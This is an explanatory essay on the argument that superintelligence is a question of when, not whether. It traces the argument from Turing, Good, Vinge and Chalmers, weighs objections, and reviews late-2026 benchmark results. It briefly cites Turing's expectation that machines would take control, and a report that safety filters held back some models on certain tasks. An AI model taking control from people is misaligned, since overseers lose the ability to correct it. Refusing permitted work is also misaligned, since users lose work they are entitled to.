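# The "tripwire" argument: why many researchers think superintelligence is a question of when, not whether

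## What the tripwire argument says and where it comes from

A superintelligence, in the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. Many researchers nonetheless expect that somebody will, and treat the date as the main open question. The writer Tim Urban gave this expectation a popular image in January 2015, on his blog Wait But Why. Perhaps, he suggested, intelligence creeps upward through evolution until some species becomes able to create machine superintelligence, and that level is like a tripwire: whoever reaches it sets off a worldwide explosion that decides a new future for all living things. A huge part of the scientific community, Urban reported, believed that it was "not a matter of whether we'll hit that tripwire, but when". (In AI safety the same word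 also means a test that triggers a shutdown or a safeguard, which is a different thing.)

The thinkers Urban had been reading disagreed mostly about when superintelligence would arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others expected it within a few decades. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the psychologist Gary Marcus thought Kurzweil vastly underestimated the difficulty, while Bostrom thought neither group had grounds for certainty. Of the camps Urban listed, only the one he illustrated with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that there was a tripwire at all. Later that year, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that he could see no principle that would stop an AI from becoming more intelligent than any living person. He expected competition between governments and companies to push engineers to build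 one. He also admitted that we don't understand what we mean by "intelligence", which makes any date very uncertain.

Urban later wrote that "AGI isn't the tripwire, ASI is". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, and ASI is artificial superintelligence. (Definitions of AGI vary, and Urban's was stricter, requiring at least human level "across the board".) His original passage put the tripwire at the point where a species is *able* to build a superintelligence, while the later remark makes the superintelligence itself the tripwire. Once a species is able to build one, somebody still has to decide to do so, and a good part of the dispute concerns that decision.

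Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion would occur if AI drove its own progress so fast that years of advances took months or less. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

### Turing, Good and Vinge

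The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) thought it probable that once machine thinking had started it would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He said little about how this would happen. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a machine that is good enough can start designing an even better one, and that at that point an "explosion" will clearly occur. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

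The most quoted version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. If people designed the machine, it would be a better designer than they were, so it should be able to produce a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, he added, people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. Quotations sometimes omit that condition.

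Good's definition already describes a superintelligence, so his argument covers what would follow the first one and gives no reason to think one will be built. For that he had only a forecast. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. The failed forecast suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. It is little evidence about the step from the first machine to the next, since nobody has yet had an ultraintelligent machine with which to test it.

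Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea as "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away. He based his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he also described how he could be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the machines of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

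Vinge also claimed that people would not stop the work. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he argued, work would go on, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Good's argument includes no such claim. Urban's "not whether, but when" depends on this claim or a similar one, since a technology that people can build won't arrive if they choose not to build it.

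### Chalmers's premises

For decades discussion of all this took place mostly outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted a version with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false and bear the cost of denying it. He distinguishes levels of machine intelligence. "AI" in his usage means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, and here he sets the bar very high: as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes, in paraphrase:

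1. Absent defeaters, someone will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls premises 1 to 3 the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He supports equivalence by arguing that we might emulate a brain and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For extension, he points out that people soon improve on almost every program they write, and for amplification he draws on Good's argument. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are more cautious than the dates Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had given. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over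 one half.

Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument, which supports premise 3, needs only a machine a bit more intelligent than its makers, whereas Good had to assume one far beyond every human. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever or whatever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that every system in the series can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. Then the system *n* generations after AI₁ is at least *n*δ more intelligent than AI₁, and enough generations will reach any level, including AI++. This requires a strong assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is perhaps the best place for an opponent to attack, and in a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly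 disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

Every line of the argument assumes there are no defeaters. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial (superintelligence will happen unless something prevents it). For example, if building AI+ turned out to be beyond anyone's ability, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater.

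The conclusion is conditional. In his summary of the argument, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) called AI++ likely but "not quite inevitable". Urban's slogan leaves out the condition, although one of the surveys of AI experts he relied on included it in the question, with respondents instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

### Arrival and suddenness

Urban's tripwire image combines two claims that need different support. One is that superintelligence will arrive, and the other is that it will arrive suddenly once we pass some threshold. He illustrated the suddenness by drawing intelligence as a staircase. A self-improving machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but by the time it was ten steps above us, it might be climbing four steps every second. Yet he estimated that superintelligence would come twenty years after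 AGI, which is fast by historical standards but too slow to fit the image of a tripwire.

For superintelligence to arrive, machines with human-level general intelligence have to be attainable, there has to be plenty of room above the human level, and people (or their machines) have to keep working until they get there. It does not require a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If human engineers, with no help from AI, improved their systems by the same modest amount every year, the systems would still pass the human level in some year and be further past it the next, because nothing about steady progress makes it stop at that level. A sudden arrival requires the same three conditions, plus a feedback loop strong enough to compress the transition into a short time.

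Chalmers also treats timing separately. He notes that the argument from δ leads to AI++ but does not show that it will arrive "soon after" AI+, because the argument does not specify how long each generation takes. To support the timing, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

Chalmers also describes an older argument about timing, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four, so in theory speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, though the limit may be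 far above human speed. Chalmers calls this process a speed explosion. In principle, it could happen with no gain in intelligence beyond speed, and an intelligence explosion could happen without it.

The claim that superintelligence will arrive does need some time limit, or it becomes too easy to satisfy. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture keeps accumulating, he argued, so ordinary growth would get us to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best and far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. I think Chalmers has the stronger argument, at least on IQ.

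Steady progress in AI would have to be much faster than the rise in IQ scores to matter on a scale of centuries.

Critics often dispute only how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that the claim that self-improving agents will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Even if he is right, superintelligence could still arrive gradually.

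The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has shifted. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, so their definition included superintelligence as the endpoint. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The summary by GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, describes the explosion in terms of pace, as years of AI progress in months or less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise looks at whether the loop can sustain itself, accelerating AI progress even with no growth in human researchers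 or in compute (the stock of computing hardware). Under these newer definitions, an explosion could end before AI reaches superintelligence, and superintelligence could also arrive without one.

How likely, then, is arrival? Several things have to be true together, so the probability is a product:

P(arrival) = P(attainable) × P(room above, given attainable) × P(work continues, given both)

If each of the three factors is 0.9, a number chosen only for illustration, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Someone who finds every step very likely should therefore still leave more than one chance in four that superintelligence does not arrive this way. For the product to reach 0.95, which is closer to what "when, not whether" suggests, each factor would have to be about 0.98.

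The word "given" matters because a person who multiplies three separate gut feelings will get too low a number. If engineers have already reached the human level with a method that keeps improving as they extend it, room above that level is more probable than it looked beforehand. The product also covers only one route. Vinge listed others, such as biological improvement of the human intellect, and any chance that those succeed adds to the total. The probability of sudden arrival is the probability of arrival multiplied by the probability of a strong enough feedback loop given arrival. With an invented 0.5 for the second factor, 0.73 falls to about 0.36.

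## Can a machine match human general intelligence?

Chalmers's route to superintelligence starts with a machine that matches human general intelligence. The simplest reason to think such a machine is possible is that general intelligence already exists in the physical world. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and as far as anyone can tell, its cells follow the same physics and chemistry as everything else. If those cells produce intelligence, then a physical system can be generally intelligent, and the remaining question is whether people can build one from something other than living tissue.

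Some people reject the premise that the mind is purely physical. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, holds that reality extends beyond the physical world. He compares the brain to a radio, whose circuits can interfere with the music or stop it but don't compose it. Brain injuries don't fit this comparison well. Damage to the hippocampus can leave a person able to talk and reason but unable to form new memories, and other injuries take away the ability to plan or to recognise faces. Damage to a radio makes everything it plays sound worse, but doesn't remove one of the musicians' skills and leave the rest. Even if the human mind were immaterial, that would stop machines from matching us only if the work required an immaterial mind, and Klainerman himself expects machines to increasingly outperform people at tasks we have traditionally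 treated as measures of intelligence.

### Copying a brain

The most direct way to build an artificial brain is to copy an existing one. Chalmers used this emulation argument to support his first premise. An emulation would begin with a scan that records a brain's cells and how they connect. Programmers would model how each cell's output depends on its inputs, then run all the models together on a computer connected to a real or simulated body. If every simulated part responds to its inputs as the original part does, the whole will respond as the original brain would and solve the problems that the person could solve. Just as a copyist can reproduce a book in a language he can't read, people could emulate a brain without understanding how intelligence works.

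Emulating a human brain is difficult because of the detail required. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each connection changes with learning. If intelligence depends on chemistry that today's neuron models leave out, an emulation has to include that chemistry too, which makes it more expensive. These difficulties affect when emulation could happen and how much it would cost. To show that it could *never* work, a critic has to name something in the brain that no computer can imitate, and the physicist Roger Penrose is one of the few who have tried.

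### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers's other argument for that premise is that evolution produced us without foresight. It is meant to support a stronger conclusion, that engineers can probably build human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people mastered it.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The first is that if evolution, a blind search, found a workable design for general intelligence, such designs can't be very rare, and clever engineers should find one too. The second is that researchers could rerun the search on fast computers with genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary and select candidate designs over many generations.

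Rerunning evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom started from about 10¹⁹ insects alive at one time, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. To simulate that many over a billion years of evolution, and finish within a year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications) per second (FLOP/s), depending on how detailed the model neurons are. (The inputs they list seem to put the lower bound nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they estimated that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, or mutations that are always fatal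 but keep recurring. For all anyone knows, Shulman and Bostrom wrote, this might save 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25. The argument therefore relies on evolution's success as a clue to how hard intelligence is to engineer.

The fact that evolution produced human intelligence may be very weak evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because every evolved civilisation finds itself on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. Suppose that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces a human-level mind. The inhabitants of that planet would still observe that evolution had succeeded, just as we do. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

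The strength of this objection depends on a dispute about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman who knows this discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as if she were a random member of all the observers who exist. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails would put only one person in a hundred there, so she concludes with probability 100/101 that the coin landed heads. Under the *self-indication assumption*, her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from her room number and leaves her at even odds.

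With self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, because every evolved observer finds that evolution succeeded on their planet. If we add self-indication, easy evolution becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as hard evolution, given equal odds to begin with, because it would put observers like us on that many more planets. That would fully restore the argument, but the same principle also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that one gave the idea any chance at all beforehand. Anyone who finds that absurd has to rely on the biological evidence instead.

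Biology provides some evidence that intelligence isn't exceedingly hard to evolve. Selection effects guarantee that we find intelligence in our own ancestry but not in other lineages, so independent cases count as evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also very clever. But nervous systems evolved only once, so that step could have been luck, and no other living species has reached the human level, perhaps because we took over the niche and drove the other hominids extinct. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that without the self-indication assumption the record is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. They still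 think the record should raise our confidence in human-level AI, because it rules out many of the particular ways that evolving intelligence could have been hard.

The selection effect weakens only the claim that the problem is easy. Even if the first brain took extraordinary luck to evolve, brains now exist, and people can examine them, imitate them and learn from what they produce. Learning from what they produce turned out to matter most. Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to predict text that people wrote, so the developers start from the output of evolved minds instead of repeating the search that led to them.

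### How much computing power a brain needs

Even a perfect design would be useless if no computer could run it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. It adds up the work of the brain's parts. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total lies between 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The functional method starts with the computing power that artificial systems need to roughly match one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and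 scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does.

The limit method uses physics to put an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and if each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. He treats the communication method, which uses the bandwidth between neurons, only briefly.

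Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that this needs more than 10²¹. He warns that these are rough estimates and that the field has no consensus. At the time, an Nvidia V100 chip provided about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer provided 4 × 10¹⁷ for about a billion dollars. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 chip, launched in 2022, performs just under 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which roughly matches Carlsmith's central figure. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, which companies were building by 2024, nominally reaches 10²⁰.

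Besides raw speed, a system needs enough memory and a fast way to move data around. Someone also has to produce the software, which in machine learning takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions used about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Still, the comparison with the brain makes it hard to argue that computers are too slow.

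### Arguments that it can never happen

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the sceptic in Urban's survey of opinion, argued that machines can't think in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He said that skilled drivers and chess players don't consult rules. They see what matters in a situation, an ability they learned through having a body and living among other people. AI researchers of the time were trying to write expertise down as explicit rules, and Dreyfus thought this would fail because most of what an expert knows can't be written down. He was largely right about those programs. But a neural network, a program controlled by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, learns a skill from examples without anybody stating the rules. Dreyfus later granted that such networks escaped his original objection, though he doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise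 the way people do.

Klainerman also argues that written texts record ideas after someone has put them into words, and leave out the act of imagination that produced them. He asks what the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. This is a fair question about method, but it doesn't show that optimisation can't lead to new concepts. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not calculus, and still produced brains that invented it.

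John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this man does. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. This dispute doesn't affect the question of superintelligence, because Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Similarly, if a machine could design a better machine, the result would be the same whether or not it understood what it was doing.

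Another well-known argument rests on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In 1931 he proved that any consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic has a true sentence with no proof in that system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no machine can equal the human mind, since every machine is a formal system. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

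The argument's weak point is its claim that the mathematician can "see" that the sentence is true. She knows this only if she knows that the system is consistent, and she has no way to know that for a system rich enough to capture all her own reasoning. Gottlob Frege, one of the great logicians, built a foundation for arithmetic on principles he believed were sound, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. An AI system also doesn't have to behave like a formal system that outputs only proven theorems. It can guess, make mistakes and correct them, as people do. Klainerman, who is skeptical of predictions about AGI, notes that the related results of Church and Turing don't rule out automated proof search. They mean that no procedure can settle *every* problem, and nobody has shown that human beings have such a procedure. Penrose's physical hypothesis would matter if it were true,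 but there is little evidence for it, and engineers might still be able to build a device that used the same physics.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue more broadly in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible, because computers can run only mathematical models and mathematics can't adequately model brains, languages or societies. These complex systems, they say, keep exchanging energy with their surroundings and changing which variables matter, so they never settle into a pattern that a modeller can sample. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis against the reply that brains are physical and physical systems are computable. That reply draws on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a big enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes.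 Its strongest form relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate every physical process.

Neither of these quite defeats Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The approximation theorems concern a fixed function, which Landgrebe and Smith deny the brain is, and don't explain how to find the right network. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a widely held but unproven view about physics. The problem with their argument is the step from modelling to building, because predicting what a particular brain will do next is a different task from making something that does the same kind of work. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain in Vienna a year from today, but it does produce realistic weather. Similarly, engineers have trained language models that hold conversations in English, although nobody has an adequate mathematical theory of English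 conversation.

The most formal and most recent objection is a theorem that Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They took it to show that achieving AGI through machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. They imagined an engineer who has ideal data, can use any learning method, and wants a program that matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argued that no efficient method is guaranteed to find such a program unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

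*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) traces the flaw in van Rooij and colleagues' proof to a mismatch between the proof and the text around it. Their abstract and introduction describe pairs of situations and human behaviours, but the proof in the appendix allows the pairs to come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these distributions are as scrambled as a good cipher, so no efficient learner could learn them, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them. The 2024 paper also gives reasons to doubt that anyone can repair the proof. A repair would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to account for the fact that every real learning system favours some kinds of pattern over others. The paper does agree with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved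 AGI to be inevitable.

### Doubts about language models

Even a sound version of the theorem would have applied only to learning from data, not to brain emulation. Many prominent sceptics make an even narrower claim, that *today's* method won't match human general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known example. He has said that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, but he doesn't believe language models will do it. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an alternative.

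LeCun argues that a language model's errors accumulate because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens has a probability of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of staying correct. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is about 37% for a thousand tokens and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. Another of his arguments is about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from text, and the child's data are about the physical world. He wants systems that learn a *world model*, an internal simulation of how things will change, and use it to plan.

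The error calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can't recover from one, but current systems check their work and go back when something fails. The data argument is harder to answer, especially for robots. If LeCun is right, the companies relying on language models will have to change their approach, which could take many years. Superintelligence would come later than they expect, but the tripwire argument would still hold.

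On a podcast in 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, similarly called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money away from other approaches (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Results on his tests have since provided some of the best evidence against that view of language models.

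### Where general ability stands in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well a system copes with something new. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the system took, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level, and a system gets no extra credit for beating the human. At launch the best model scored 0.37%.

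Scores then rose quickly, and they depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own settings |
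|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness.

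ARC Prize prefers to compare companies using the Standard harness, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that a harness built for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. By that rule, the higher score is legitimate, because the setting lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, as a human player does, and provides no information about the game.

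Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize compared it with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. In its notes, Astra wrote each game's rules in a compact algebra of its own and used them to plan. At least for simple games, this looks much like the world model that LeCun says is missing.

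ARC Prize nonetheless declines to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, unlike the real world. Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $139 a game even if it covered all 135, while the human testers received about $13 per attempt and a $5 bonus for each game they completed.

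Part of the rise may also come from practice on this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

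The weaknesses are clearer in ordinary work. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Scores are much lower on longer tasks. On 2 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a benchmark of realistic tasks from 11 fields with a limit of eight hours each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 12% of the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on 10.9% and Astra on 9.6%. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon five days before the benchmark, and PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports Google's claim that the model tops a leading index of model ability.

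SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra in three of the fields, and that Astra comes first when those fields are excluded. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit from showing where models fail. There is also no human score on the same tasks, so 12% can't be read as a fraction of human ability. But every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Many people who can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in a few minutes could also learn to do legal work with training. Astra has mastered the games but still fails at legal work, which is hard to reconcile with human-level general intelligence.

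## Is there much room above the human level?

Even if engineers build a system that does everything about as well as the people who do it for a living, superintelligence will be possible only if ability can go beyond that level. It would be surprising if the human brain were the limit, because evolution shaped it under constraints that have little to do with thinking. It has to run on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, since our ancestors started one soon (by evolutionary standards) after they became able to. People also differ a good deal in ability despite having the same basic kind of brain, so at least the average person isn't at the limit.

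A better reason to expect progress to stop near the human level is that language models learn mostly from human writing, and a model that only imitates people may never surpass them. But in mathematics and coding, as Chan and colleagues point out, models now also make their own attempts and learn from whether those succeed. Where a computer can check the answer, the best human answer doesn't limit how good a model can become. In biology and other fields where feedback comes from slow and noisy experiments, progress could stay near the human level for longer.

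### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would do a decade of human thinking in about five minutes. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, much as a research institute outperforms a single scientist. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and also much smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

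Urban argues in Wait But Why that the quality of intelligence matters most. He thinks speeding up a chimpanzee's brain thousands of times wouldn't bring it to our level, because the chimp couldn't work out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of tools even if it had a decade to try.

The physicist David Deutsch disputes the comparison. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, so other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory. On this view, the step from ape to human was a change that happens only once. But even if Deutsch is right, greater speed and memory could take a mind far above the human level. For example, no person could follow an argument that takes a thousand years to read, even if they could understand each line.

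### What machines have that brains lack

Some of the physical differences are very large. The first two rows below use figures from Bostrom's book, and the last assumes a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second (light) |
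| Power | about 20 watts | about 70 million watts |

The ten-million-fold difference in switching speed doesn't carry over to total computing power, because a brain has hundreds of trillions of connections working at the same time. Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain is about what one H100 can do. Today's systems can also be slow at real work, as Astra is at everyday computer tasks.

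Signal speed limits how large a mind can be while its parts still communicate quickly. If any two parts have to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain with the fastest nerve fibres can be at most 60 centimetres across. With signals that travel at the speed of light, the limit is 1,500 kilometres.

People can also keep only about four things in mind at once, while current language models can work with hundreds of thousands of words. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. An ordinary phone can store hundreds of times that amount, though the brain may well hold more than Landauer estimated, because he counted only what people could show they remembered in tests.

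Unlike human minds, software can be copied and edited. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a lawyer or physicist, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold, all with the same skills. Its engineers can also change one copy, test it, and delete it if it turns out worse.

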